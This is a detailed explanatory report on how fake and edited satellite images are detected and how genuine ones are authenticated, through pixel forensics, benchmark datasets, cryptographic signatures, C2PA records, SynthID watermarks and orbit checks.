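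A country can also call a genuine image fake, as people have done with photographs from wars. Outside researchers are more vulnerable to this than the IAEA because they cannot send inspectors. Glaser argues that watermarking synthetic images is "easy" but leaves some of the main concerns about misinformation unresolved. Forgers can use tools that add no watermark, so a missing watermark does not prove an image is real. Glaser would ideally have all authentic images carry a mark instead, so that a researcher accused of faking a silo field could show where the picture came from.

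## Detecting synthetic images from their pixels

When an image carries no mark of its origin, software can search its pixels for traces of a generator or an editing tool. Developers of these detectors often report scores above 95%. The scores drop on images from generators or sources that were absent from the training data. When fakes are rare, most of the images that even a good detector flags are real.

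### Judging an image and locating an edit

Detection means judging whether an image is false, and localisation means finding the pixels that someone changed. Abady and colleagues define both with a mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 for every changed pixel and a 0 for every unchanged one. A detector gives the whole image one score, the estimated likelihood that it contains anything false. A localiser estimates the mask itself, often as a heatmap.

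Localisation matters most for edited images. The fake airliner in the earlier example fills 80 by 80 pixels of a 4,096 by 4,096 image. An analyst who learns only that the image is probably false still has nearly 17 million pixels to search, and might discard a picture that is 99.96% genuine. Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a “Real or Fake” Label* argues that the location of a change often matters more to an analyst than the verdict on the whole image.

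A localiser that marked nothing would be right about 99.96% of those pixels, so researchers use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, instead of accuracy. If a localiser marks 8,000 pixels and 5,600 of them are among the 6,400 that changed, its precision is 70%, its recall is 87.5%, and its F1 is 0.78.

Locating an edit is usually harder than detecting one. Abady and colleagues describe a 2018 method that learned what 64-by-64-pixel patches of genuine Landsat images look like and treated anything unusual as suspicious. Given a spliced image and a genuine one, it would rank the spliced image as more suspicious about 90% of the time. It scored 12% out of a possible 100% on a measure of how well it located the edits.

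The size of satellite images makes forgeries harder to detect. Software usually cuts the images into patches or shrinks them, and Niloy, Bhaumik and Woo (2023) point out in *HRFNet* that either approach can blur the border between real and forged areas. Their network examines the image at both scales and looks for resampling, the slight smoothing that resizing leaves behind. A careful forger has to resize a spliced object to match its new surroundings, which can leave this trace.

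### Traces that software looks for

Most forensic methods assume that every operation on an image leaves a trace. A phone camera, for example, reconstructs colours from a grid of filters and then compresses the picture as a JPEG, and both steps leave regular patterns that an edit disturbs. Satellite images are processed differently. In the doctoral thesis *Fighting Misinformation in Satellite Imagery*, Serfaty (2025) found that forensic tools for photographs missed even simple forgeries in Sentinel-2 images because the patterns they rely on were absent.

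Texture can also help identify synthetic images. Generated fields may be too smooth, and generated roofs may repeat. Some repetition is too faint to see but shows up in a frequency analysis, which breaks an image down into waves of different widths. Many generators enlarge a small grid of numbers in steps, which can leave a pattern that recurs every few pixels. A pattern that recurs every 8 pixels fits 32 times into a tile 256 pixels wide, so the analysis shows an unusual peak at 32 cycles per tile.

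Genuine satellite images can also contain marks that resemble a generator's. *SFNet* (2025) attributes these to the atmosphere, shifts in the measured radiation and complicated processing. It combines texture and frequency features because neither kind is reliable alone.

Sensor noise can link an image to the instrument that took it. Each light-sensitive element in a sensor responds slightly more or less strongly than its neighbours. A simple model of the recorded brightness is

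y = x (1 + k) + n

where x is the true brightness, k is the element's fixed deviation and n is random noise. Combining many images cancels most of the random noise and leaves k, which works like a fingerprint. Researchers call it photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. A hangar from another satellite's image, or from a generator, would lack the right fingerprint.

In an ordinary camera, each pixel has its own sensor element, so the fingerprint is a grid. Sentinel-2 sweeps a line of elements over the ground, so each element produces a column of the raw image. In *Pushbroom Satellite Source Identification Using PRNU*, Serfaty, Gardella and colleagues therefore use a one-dimensional fingerprint for each of the satellite's detectors. A few images are enough to build a reliable one. Serfaty's thesis describes the signal as weaker than in consumer cameras but stable enough to help identify a source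 or reveal tampering. Orthorectification moves and blends pixels, so the fingerprint is presumably harder to recover from a finished map-like product than from raw data.

*Detecting Forged Sentinel-2 Images Through Parallax-Based Cloud Analysis* (Serfaty, Bammey and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to detect pasted clouds. The satellite records its colour bands a moment apart as it moves, so a real cloud high above the ground shifts slightly between bands. A pasted cloud may shift by the wrong amount.

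The newest detectors look for no particular trace. They start with a large vision model that has already learned from an enormous number of pictures to summarise any image as a list of numbers. One example comes from Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, who leave a model called DINOv3 unchanged and train a single layer on top of it:

score = σ(w · f(X) + b)

Here f(X) is the list of numbers that DINOv3 produces for image X, and training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. The function σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1.

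Arndt and colleagues tested a detector with two versions of the vision model DINOv3, one trained on 493 million satellite images and the other on 1.7 billion general pictures from the web. On unfamiliar satellite images, the detector was right 77% of the time with the satellite-trained version and 82% with the web-trained version. They think the greater variety of the web pictures explains the difference.

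### The images that detectors learn from

A detector can only be as good as its examples. These are the main public collections of fake overhead images:

| Data set | Year | Source of real images | How the fakes were made | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSI | 2021 | Google Earth | CycleGAN | 4,032 | 4,032 |
| DM-AER | 2022 | Million-AID | StyleGAN2, a GAN | 140,000 | 1,000,000 |
| FLDCF | 2024 | Vaihingen and LoveDA | Inpainting with RePaint and LaMa | 2,846 | 8,350 |
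| RSFAKE-1M | 2025 | Functional Map of the World | Several diffusion models | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| GDD | 2026 | Six collections | Seven diffusion models, one GAN, splicing and copying | 8,500 | 9,910 |

FSI is the set that Zhao's team made for the Tacoma experiment. The real images in the other sets come from existing research collections.

The larger sets have serious flaws. Arndt and colleagues list blurriness, warped objects and website logos among the visible faults in older fakes, in their earlier paper presenting 30 real and 30 fake images. A detector can score well by recognising such faults without learning anything that would help it detect better fakes. RSFAKE-1M includes inpainted images but no masks showing where the edits are.

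FLDCF does have masks, but its edits are unrealistic. Software blanked out random areas and tried to restore what had been there, which a forger would have no reason to do.

Arndt and colleagues name FLDCF and their own 60-image set as the only earlier public collections with masks for satellite images. They seem to have overlooked *Comprehensive Dataset of Synthetic and Manipulated Overhead Imagery for Development and Evaluation* (2023), which includes real images, images partly or wholly generated with a diffusion model, and masks.

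### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most detectors of synthetic images are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network classifies an image by combining features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and compares every square with every other, which makes it easier to detect identical storage tanks in distant parts of the image.

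Yerzhanuly (2025), in *Deepfake Geography*, compared a transformer and a convolutional network on about 134,000 images from DM-AER and FSI, though the paper's methods section gives an exact count of 138,064. Both networks had already been trained on ordinary pictures, and Yerzhanuly trained only their final layers. The transformer classified 95.1% of the test images correctly and the convolutional network 87.0%.

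Heatmaps of what influenced each network fit this result. The convolutional network was influenced mainly by details such as the edge of a lake. In a fake industrial site, the transformer responded to the overly regular spacing of tanks and pipes across the whole scene. The convolutional network also misclassified some genuine deserts, cloudy stretches of ocean and noisy tiles as fake.

Yerzhanuly concludes that transformers are inherently better at this task and more robust to new kinds of image. The evidence does not establish the first conclusion, because training only the last layer may have limited the convolutional network's performance. Fischinger, Hasenbalg and colleagues (2026), in *Media Intelligence Platform*, compared the same two designs on ordinary pictures but retrained more of the convolutional network, and one version of it beat the transformer on five of eight test sets.

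The experiment did not test the second conclusion, because the training and test images came from the same two data sets, DM-AER and FSI. An earlier method had already reached 99.5% on these sets, according to Yerzhanuly. Scores this high mostly show that the data sets are easy.

### GDD and its three tests

Arndt and colleagues designed the Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset (GDD) to test detectors on unfamiliar images. It has 18,410 images, about 2% as many as RSFAKE-1M, but they are much more varied. The 9,910 fakes consist of 7,500 wholly synthetic images and 2,410 edited ones.

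Eight generators made the synthetic images. DiffusionSat, GeoSynth, RSPaint and NeDS, which simulates disaster damage, specialise in overhead images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two versions of Flux 2 are general-purpose diffusion models. R3GAN is a recent GAN that the team trained on satellite images. For most models that accept text, a language model wrote the prompts by describing real satellite images in 40 to 60 words.

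The detectors trained on real images from three collections and fakes from five generators. They then took three tests:

- **In-domain:** new images from the same collections and generators.
- **Cross-generator:** real images from the same collections, but fakes from RSPaint, GeoSynth and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which the detectors had not met.
- **Cross-domain:** the same unfamiliar fakes, with real images from three new collections called OrbitalNet, DOTA and INRIA.

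The team tested five detectors. DINOv3-sup, a simple detector with a single trained layer, and SimLBR both use DINOv3. UnivFD, AIDE and Co-SPY use CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words. AIDE and Co-SPY also measure fine detail.

| Detector | Accuracy, in-domain | Accuracy, cross-generator | Accuracy, cross-domain | Unfamiliar fakes caught | Real images passed, familiar collections | Real images passed, new collections |
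|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 72% | 55% | 68% |
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 79% | 98% | 82% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% | 83% | 89% | 54% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 72% | 97% | 93% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 78% | 92% | 79% |

AIDE's accuracy fell from 99% to 89% when the fakes came from generators new to it, and to 81% when the real images also came from new collections. Both harder tests used the same fakes, so the second drop came entirely from false alarms. AIDE wrongly flagged about 2% of the real images from familiar collections and 18% of those from new ones.

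Detection rates also varied widely around these averages, depending on the generator. DINOv3-sup caught 97% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 87% of GeoSynth's, but only 30% of RSPaint's. RSPaint's images start from real ones, and Arndt and colleagues describe them as highly realistic. Many of the Stable Diffusion images were recognizable as synthetic from their symmetrical layouts or grids of tiny buildings. Forgers are more likely to use an editing model like RSPaint, so the 30% rate is probably more relevant than the higher ones.

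The team also trained each detector on one data set and tested it on the others. After training on FSI, AIDE scored 100% on that data set but 41% on RSFAKE-1M, which is worse than chance. Across all five detectors, the average score on unfamiliar data sets was 60% after training on FSI, 64% after DM-AER, 63% after RSFAKE-1M and 71% after GDD. Variety in the training data evidently helps more than volume. But 71% is still poor, and none of GDD's generators is a closed commercial editor like the one Google put into Google Earth.

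### Why unfamiliar real images cause false alarms

A detector learns a boundary between the real and fake images in its training data, so it can misclassify a genuine image that differs from the real ones it was trained on. SimLBR deliberately draws a tight boundary around real images, which helps it catch fakes from new generators. Arndt and colleagues found a tight boundary risky for satellite images, because a new sensor or a change in processing can make genuine pictures look quite different.

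But the sensor is only part of the explanation. DINOv3-sup wrongly flagged 40 of the 333 real images from OrbitalNet, whose images come from the same four satellites as two of the training collections. It wrongly flagged 25 of 333 from DOTA and 2 of 334 from INRIA, which uses images taken from aircraft.

The content of the pictures seems to matter more here. The hardest real images to classify from OrbitalNet showed clouds, landscapes without buildings or trees, or scenes with little contrast. Such pictures contain little detail for a detector to use and may resemble the overly smooth output of a generator. The hardest DOTA images included greyscale ones. Detectors had little trouble with sharp pictures full of boats, vehicles and sports courts.

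Raising the contrast of the OrbitalNet images reduced AIDE's false alarms from 100 to 81 and SimLBR's from 87 to 63. But DINOv3-sup's rose from 40 to 44, so higher contrast doesn't help every detector. An agency could instead train a detector on genuine images from every satellite it uses. Many of these would need to show empty desert, since that landscape causes false alarms and remote military sites are often in it.

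### Finding the edited pixels

GDD's edited images fall into six groups. The first two contain a random square copied from another image or from elsewhere in the same image. The next two contain a recognisable object, such as a plane or bridge, copied from the same two sources. In the fifth, RSPaint generates an object and software copies only that object into the original image. The sixth keeps the whole image as RSPaint redrew it.

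For pasted objects and for the fifth group, software also softened the edges. If I<sub>new</sub> is the added content and I<sub>old</sub> the original, the result is

I = α I<sub>new</sub> + (1 − α) I<sub>old</sub>

where α falls gradually from 1 inside the object to 0 outside it. This hides the border that splicing leaves.

Arndt and colleagues tested TruFor, a localiser that combines the visible content with a map of the image's noise. The table gives its F1 scores before and after training on GDD:

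| Edit | TruFor as released | After training on GDD |
|---|---|---|
| Square from another image | 0.823 | 0.867 |
| Object from another image | 0.689 | 0.824 |
| Square from the same image | 0.731 | 0.802 |
| Object from the same image | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Generated object, copied into the original | 0.684 | 0.890 |
| Whole image redrawn | 0.354 | 0.747 |
| Average | 0.620 | 0.795 |

Objects copied from one part of an image to another remained the hardest to find. Such an object shares the sensor, lighting and processing history of its new surroundings, so there is little mismatch to detect. An analyst might do better by looking for duplicated details, such as identical stains on the wings of two aircraft.

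Training a localiser on one dataset can make it worse on another. After training on FLDCF, TruFor scored 0.951 on FLDCF's test images but 0.266 on GDD, where it had scored 0.620 without the extra training. It had apparently learned the quirks of two inpainting programs.

Training on GDD does not solve this problem either. The version of TruFor trained on GDD scored 0.411 on FLDCF, lower than the released version's 0.486. Its score of 0.795 therefore reflects how well it finds the kinds of edit it was trained on. RSPaint made all the generative edits in GDD, and Arndt and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test edits made by other models.

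### When fakes are rare

The detector DINOv3-sup passes 97% of real images from familiar collections and catches 72% of fakes from new generators. At those rates, an agency that ran it on a million images, 100 of them fake, would catch 72 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 30,000 real images.

If p is the share of images that are fake, t the share of fakes that the detector catches and f the share of real images that it wrongly flags, the share of flagged images that are really fake is

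p t / (p t + (1 − p) f)

In this example, only about one in 418 flagged images (0.24%) is fake. Spending five minutes on each flagged image would take 2,500 hours and would still miss the 28 fakes that the detector did not flag. If the real images also came from new collections, false alarms would rise to about 70,000.

For half of the flagged images to be fake, the detector would have to flag only about one real image in 14,000 while catching 72% of the fakes. None of the GDD results comes close to this. Several detectors struggle with the same cloudy and featureless scenes, which limits the benefit of adding a second one. If the two detectors' errors were independent and equally frequent, both would wrongly flag only about 900 real images.

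The same detector is much more useful on images already under suspicion. Suppose a fact-checker has collected 1,000 images and half of them are fake. The detector would flag 360 fakes and 15 real images. Since 96% of the flagged images would be fake, a flag would be a good reason to investigate. But the detector would also pass 140 fakes along with 485 real images. More than a fifth of the images it passed would be fake, so a pass would be weak evidence that an image is genuine.

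### What copying and screenshots remove

Many forensic traces consist of tiny differences between neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression discards this kind of detail to save space. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of broad and fine waves, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. This can erase a faint pattern of one or two brightness levels, as it did with the photographs that CycleGAN encoded in its maps.

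Shrinking an image has a similar effect. If a phone displays a picture 4,096 pixels wide on a screen 1,080 pixels wide, each screen pixel blends about 14 of the original ones. Buildings and roads remain visible, but most pixel-level noise averages out. A screenshot saves only the blended version.

Real and fake images therefore become harder to tell apart as they spread. Repeated compression and resizing also add new irregularities to genuine images. Fischinger and colleagues note that methods based on compression marks, sensor noise or duplicated texture become less reliable after strong processing. Developers can train a detector for this by randomly compressing and blurring its training images, as AIDE's developers do, but this cannot recover traces the file no longer contains.

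Results on ordinary pictures suggest that the loss is large. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* that leading free detectors reach F1 scores of only 0.41 to 0.77 on a collection of fakes that had circulated in public. New generators probably also account for some of these low scores. GDD has no separate test for screenshots or repeatedly compressed copies, so its results are most relevant to an agency that receives original files, and a journalist checking a post on X should expect worse results.

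### Verisat

The European Space Agency has supported a detection tool for people who do not build their own. ESA's *Verisat.AI* describes the tool, Verisat, which lets users upload a satellite image and returns a confidence score and a heatmap of suspicious areas. Its developers trained the prototype on genuine ESA images and on synthetic ones from tools such as Stable Diffusion, and they plan to monitor new generators.

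The project team finished a feasibility study in 2025. By August of that year, it had a public demonstration website, had consulted more than 30 journalists and media professionals, and was looking for further funding and pilot customers. A defence contractor had also shown interest.

ESA says the prototype detected AI-generated satellite images with more than 95% accuracy, but gives no separate figures for false alarms, new generators or small edits. Given the GDD results, 95% accuracy on familiar images would be unremarkable. The heatmap may be the more useful feature for a newsroom, since a journalist can compare the marked area with another picture of the same place.

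### How well people do

People also make mistakes when trying to spot synthetic images. In *Evaluation of synthetic aerial imagery using unconditional generative adversarial networks*, Yates, Hart and colleagues (2022) showed 94 people pairs of small overhead images, one real and one from StyleGAN2, and asked which was fake. With no time limit, participants were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

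Experience seemed to help. The 60 people who said they had little experience with overhead images scored 63%, the 24 with moderate experience scored 77%, and the 8 with a lot of experience scored 84%. Eight people are too few for a firm conclusion. Fakes of towns were slightly easier to spot than fakes of countryside, probably because warped roofs and roads stand out more than odd-looking trees.

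This test was easier than real work because the participants knew that exactly one picture in each pair was fake. The generator is also long out of date.

In 2024, Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US government intelligence analysts, using photographs of people instead of satellite images. The analysts judged 40 pictures, attended a 30-minute lesson on the typical faults of AI images, and then judged 40 more. Their accuracy was 72% before the lesson and rose by 9 percentage points after it. A difference in difficulty between the two sets could not explain the gain, because half the analysts saw the sets in the opposite order.

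Most of the gain came from recognising real photographs, where the analysts improved by about 14 points (with a margin of error from 1 to 28 points). This is encouraging because earlier training with portraits had often made people more suspicious of genuine pictures. Practice may explain part of the gain, since no comparison group took the test twice without the lesson.

Much of the lesson would not apply to satellite images, because they don't show hands or teeth. Advice about inconsistent shadows and objects that could not work might still apply. There appears to be no published test of how well professional satellite image analysts detect fakes from current generators, so their accuracy is unknown. Such a test would have to let analysts use older images of the site, because in normal work they would seldom judge an image on its appearance alone.

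## Proving where an image came from

Detectors look for signs that an image is false. Two other methods add information when an image is made. A satellite operator can attach proof of origin to its genuine images, or the developer of a generator can put a hidden mark in the synthetic ones. Proof of origin protects the operator's own images whatever tools forgers use, but a hidden mark helps only if the forger's tool adds it.

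### Hashes and signatures

Proof of origin usually starts with a hash, a short number that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but making one pixel slightly brighter changes about half the bits in a 256-bit hash. Someone who has the original hash can therefore detect any change to the file, but can't tell from the hash whether someone added a fake hangar or only saved the picture as a slightly smaller JPEG.

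A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can edit the image and calculate a new hash. The operator therefore signs the hash with a private key, a number it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In RSA, a widely used method, the private key is d, the public key consists of e and n, and the signature s for a hash h is

s = h<sup>d</sup> mod n

The customer reverses this with

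h = s<sup>e</sup> mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. For a toy example, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. If the hash is 5, the signature is 14, because 5<sup>7</sup> is 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14. The customer calculates 14<sup>3</sup> = 2,744, gets a remainder of 5, and compares this with the hash of the file that arrived. If someone has changed a pixel and the file's hash is now 20, the numbers don't match.

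The forger would need d to sign the altered file. With n = 33, d is easy to work out because 33 is 3 times 11. But n can have more than 1,200 digits, which makes finding its factors impractical. Real signatures also pad the hash with extra data before the calculation.

The customer also has to know that the public key belongs to the operator. A trusted organisation usually issues a digital certificate, a signed statement of who owns the key.

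### Signing inside the satellite

An operator that signs finished files in its archive protects them only from later changes. If someone altered the data before the signing, the operator would put a valid signature on a false image.

*On Trusting Third-party Satellite Data* (Crosby and Brenning, 2022) proposes a device that signs images inside the satellite. The device, designed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reads the raw image directly from the sensor. It adds the time and the camera's orientation from its own clock and motion sensor, then signs everything before the satellite's main computer receives it.

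They list six things a user needs to be able to trust: the time, the location, the camera's orientation, the view, the device that took the image, and the content. A signature on the pixels alone covers only the last two. A genuine image from last week would pass that check even if someone presented it as today's.

The satellite's owner might also cheat, so Crosby and Brenning suggest testing the device after launch. In one test, a ground station sends it a random number, which the device signs along with the time and sends back. For a satellite 600 kilometres overhead, the radio signal takes about 4 milliseconds to go up and down. A longer delay than expected could mean that the satellite had passed the request to a device elsewhere, such as on the ground.

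In another test, someone shines a changing light at the satellite and checks whether the same pattern appears in the signed image. This would expose an owner who fed the device an invented scene, if the owner did not know when the test would happen.

Each image also contains the hash of the previous one. A forger who stole the private key could sign a false image, but adding it to this chain would leave either a gap or two images containing the hash of the same predecessor. A customer who bought only one image could not detect this, so someone would have to check the whole chain.

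Crosby and Brenning planned to test a prototype on the International Space Station in early 2023. Their paper describes a design, not a service that customers can buy.

### A record for every change

Satellite companies correct, sharpen, combine and crop images before delivery. These steps are legitimate, but each one invalidates a signature made on the raw image, so people who use the image later cannot verify it with that signature.

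Crosby and Brenning suggest doing the processing inside the trusted device or leaving it to the user. The first needs more computing power in orbit, and the second is impractical for customers who want a finished picture. The alternative is for everyone who changes the image to sign a record of the change. For a picture of an airfield, the records might look like this:

| Step | Signer | What the signed record contains |
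|---|---|---|
| Capture | Satellite | Hash of the raw image, time, position and viewing angle |
| Correction | Operator | Hashes before and after, software version and terrain model |
| Mosaic | Operator | Hashes of both original images and of the combined one |
| Crop | Reseller | Hashes before and after, and coordinates of the cut |
| Labels | Analyst | Hashes before and after, and a list of what the analyst added |

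A newspaper editor could start with the labelled picture and follow the hashes back to the satellite. But the records would not prove that the reseller only cropped the image. To check that, the editor would need to get the uncropped version, repeat the crop and compare the hashes. This works for simple steps like cropping, but corrections are much harder to repeat because companies often use secret software.

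ESA's *EO Data Provenance with KSI Blockchain* (2020) describes an early experiment that hashed the processing algorithms as well as the images, which would help expose changes to the correction software. The experiment kept its records in a blockchain, a shared register designed to make later changes obvious.

### Content Credentials

The best-known system for such records is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The standard covers photographs, video, sound and text.

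A content credential starts with "assertions", C2PA's term for statements about the file, such as which device captured it and what edits someone made. Software combines the assertions into a "claim" and signs it, and one assertion ties the claim to the file. When someone edits the picture, C2PA's *Content Credentials* requires the editing software to keep the earlier history and add to it. A newspaper's crop of a satellite image could then carry both the newspaper's record and the satellite company's.

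Crosby and Brenning point out that C2PA is not designed to establish whether these statements are true. A credential will pass even if a company signed a false capture date, because the check only confirms that the credential belongs to the file, has the right format and has not changed since signing.

Many websites strip the record from uploaded pictures, so people can also lose it by accident. C2PA suggests keeping copies of the record in an online repository and finding them through a "soft binding", such as a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance. This could reconnect a screenshot with its history, but a fingerprint that tolerates small changes might also match a picture with a small fake aircraft in it, so the user would still have to compare the screenshot with the original.

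The standard is in use, but participation is voluntary. In 2025 C2PA started a programme to check that devices and software implement it securely, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. In a January 2025 information sheet, the US Department of Defense calls the field "nascent and rapidly evolving" but urges organisations to start preparing. Datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal, argues that C2PA's model could be applied directly to satellite images. It is unclear whether any major satellite company has applied it.

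### The register for Sentinel images

The European Union's Copernicus programme, which includes the Sentinel satellites, already runs a public register of hashes. According to the Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem's *Traceability Service ICD* (2024), a processing centre that creates an image file can register the file's 256-bit hash in a signed entry called a trace. Further traces record when an archive copies or deletes the file, or when someone marks it as obsolete.

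A trace can also list the files used to make a new file, so a user can follow a corrected image back to the raw data. If a calibration turns out to be faulty, users can check the register to find which later products it affected.

A researcher who gets a Sentinel-2 image from a colleague can calculate the file's hash and check the register to see whether it is valid for a product of that name. This doesn't require an account, but only authorised organisations can add traces, and the register takes each organisation's name from its login. The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem also recommends registering separate hashes for the Sentinel-2 image bands, so the researcher could check the near-infrared band on its own.

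The register has three main limits. A trace begins only when a product is created and registered, so it would not expose data falsified earlier. A crop or screenshot won't match any trace, and the service does not track what users do with the images. Sentinel-2's images are also so coarse that a fighter jet would be barely visible in them.

### Prototypes for sharing proof

Copernicus uses one central register, but an analyst may combine images from several countries and companies. The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), which develops standards for geographic data, has tested ways for these countries and companies to check one another's records. *Testbed-20* (Churchyard, 2025) describes two prototypes.

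In the first scheme, from the Belgian company Spacebel, a space agency signs an image's description, which can include the hash of the downloadable file. A catalogue adds its own signature when it passes the description on, and the user checks both signatures. Spacebel simulated the space agencies' part by creating signatures in the names of ESA and others.

The second prototype, from the German company Secure Dimensions, certifies software as well as images. After someone inspects a program's code, the program accepts only images with a valid certificate and issues a new certificate for each result. The system can also prove that an image covers a certain place without revealing everything else in it. This might help an intelligence service share evidence without disclosing how large an area it had photographed.

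The EU Satellite Centre, which analyses images for European governments, contributed a plan to combine OpenStreetMap data with AI-sharpened Sentinel-2 images and certify the resulting map. Even if the certificate accurately recorded every step, the sharpened image could contain invented detail, as the enhanced picture of the Bholari hangar did.

Churchyard's report is not a standard, and it says the available tools for looking up the signers' identities are not ready for general use. NASA and NGA sponsored the next round, and OGC showed the results in May 2026, including new services for publishing and checking evidence about an image's history. The same round included work on GIMI, a file format for intelligence images that stores identifiers, precise times and security markings with the picture. NGA evidently wants better records, but these were still demonstrations.

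### What buyers require now

Commercial satellite companies rely mostly on controlling who handles their images. Stephen Wood of Vantor told SpaceNews that an unbroken record of handling shows that no outsider could have altered an image. Neither Wood nor Luke Fischer of SkyFi, an online marketplace for satellite images, mentioned cryptographic signatures in the article. Customers therefore have to trust the company's account of its security.

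The National Reconnaissance Office, which buys commercial images for American intelligence, checks its suppliers' security. SpaceNews' *NRO taps EarthDaily, Iceye, Pixxel to expand commercial data pipeline* (2026) explains that the office sorts suppliers into three groups. "Unverified" suppliers meet basic federal requirements, "industrial standard" suppliers meet requirements comparable to those for defence contractors, and "secure" suppliers can handle secret work. The American branch of Iceye, a radar satellite company, moved from "unverified" to "industrial standard" after improving its protections.

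A good rating means an outsider is less likely to be able to get into a supplier's archive and change an image. But it describes the company, so it does not help an analyst who doubts a particular file.

NGA vets images itself, and it said it could also reduce the risks of buying foreign images through supply chain checks and "data integrity practices", according to Breaking Defense's *NRO erects Buy American barriers against allied satellite data* (2021). NGA seems to have no public rule that suppliers must sign every image cryptographically, though its contracts could include such a requirement.

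### How SynthID marks generated images

Google's SynthID takes the opposite approach and marks images that AI has made or changed. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the method. After a generator finishes a picture, a program called an encoder slightly changes the pixels in a pattern people cannot see. A second program, the decoder, later looks for that pattern.

Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator. The mark can carry a small amount of data, which Google can adapt to different models and users. Google puts the mark in the pixels because people often remove metadata by accident and can easily remove it on purpose.

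The decoder's developers have to decide how strong the pattern must be to count as a mark, and when the decoder should report an inconclusive result. With a low threshold, the decoder finds more damaged marks but also flags more genuine pictures.

SynthID worked well on the Tehran Times' picture of a supposedly destroyed radar. Summers reports that Google's tool found a mark showing that Google AI had generated "all or part" of the picture, and UNB reports that BBC Verify got a similar result. The picture had spread on X, so the mark evidently survives being posted online at least sometimes.

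"All or part" is an important limitation. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* explains that the mark does not show whether AI created a picture from nothing or edited an existing one. Someone who used a Google tool to sharpen a genuine image of bomb damage could end up with a marked picture of a real event.

### When the check fails

After critics objected to Google Earth's image generator, Google said that anyone unsure about a picture could check it with the Gemini app or Google Lens, according to the Federation of American Scientists. BBC Verify and others found that this did not always work, but their reports do not show how often it fails.

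The tool can also label real pictures as AI-made. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, which the politicians denied. Their denials are not proof, but Full Fact thought the pictures appeared real. Google then updated the detector. This kind of error may do more harm than missing a mark, because it gives a government an official-looking reason to dismiss genuine evidence.

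Even a correct result may not change many minds. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that ordinary warnings often fail to stop people from following harmful AI advice. Her research concerns text, so it is only indirect evidence about images, but an invisible mark gives people even less warning than a written disclaimer.

An intelligence service would presumably be reluctant to upload a secret image to a public Google tool, so it would need a private version of the decoder.

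### Valid signatures on false pictures

A signature can show who signed an image and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the image is truthful. If Russia's Ministry of Defence had signed its MH17 pictures, the signatures would have proved only that the ministry had published them. A satellite could also correctly sign a photograph of a decoy, such as a fibreglass missile launcher.

A thief who gets the private key can sign anything in the operator's name. Once the operator discovers the theft, it can cancel the key, but customers then have to work out which images the operator signed before the theft. A government that can give the operator orders could have it sign fake images without stealing the key.

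Signed records would still have been useful in the SalamPix case, in which several German agencies distributed fake photographs. An editor who found the same picture at three agencies could have seen from the records that all three got it from the same source. The records would not have exposed the photographs as fake, because each agency could honestly have signed that it passed on the file it received.

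### Missing marks

A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery until nearly all genuine images are signed. Suppose an agency has 1,000 images, of which 10 are fake and unsigned. If operators sign 5% of the genuine ones, about 950 images are unsigned and about 1% of those are fake. If operators sign 99%, about 20 are unsigned and half of those are fake.

Wider use of watermarks helps less, because even if every commercial generator added one, a state could build its own generator that doesn't.

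## Checking an image against orbits, shadows and other sensors

Forensic detectors examine an image's pixels, and custody records show who has handled the file. An analyst can also check the scene against information from outside the file, including the positions of the satellite and the sun, how the place looked the week before, and what other sensors recorded. A better image generator does little to defeat these checks, because a picture of a hangar is wrong, however realistic it looks, if a second satellite photographed bare concrete there an hour later.

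### Whether the satellite was overhead

The US Space Force publishes the orbits of most satellites as two-line elements, short sets of numbers that free software can use to calculate a satellite's position. If a caption names a satellite, a place and a time, anyone can work out whether that satellite could have taken the picture. Luke Fischer of SkyFi recommended this check to SpaceNews. A satellite 600 kilometres up that can tilt its camera by 30 degrees can photograph places up to about 350 kilometres either side of its path, so the caption is false if the satellite was over another continent at the stated time.

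Public orbit data are accurate enough for this check. *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612* (Buitrago Montenegro, 2026) reports that predictions for ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite, were off by at most about 1 kilometre after one day and 32 kilometres after seven in 95% of cases. *How long can you trust a Starlink TLE?* (Jankovic, 2026) found a median error of about 38 kilometres after seven days for 501 Starlink satellites, a distance they travel in about five seconds. Someone checking an old picture can also use data from the same day, because the catalogue keeps past entries and updates the entries for many satellites several times a day.

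Manoeuvres cause much larger errors. On 30 September 2026 the Russian satellite Cosmos 2612 climbed by about 47 kilometres, which cut its orbits per day from about 15.08 to 14.92. A day later, a prediction made before the climb would have been wrong by about 15 minutes. Buitrago Montenegro also notes that the public catalogue may omit some satellites for national security reasons, so nobody can use it to check images from those satellites.

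A match between an image's caption and a satellite's orbit is weak evidence that the image is genuine. A forger can look up a real pass and put its time in the caption, and an edited image that keeps its true caption will always match. The check is of little use if the caption names only a company with hundreds of satellites, since one of them may well have been nearby.

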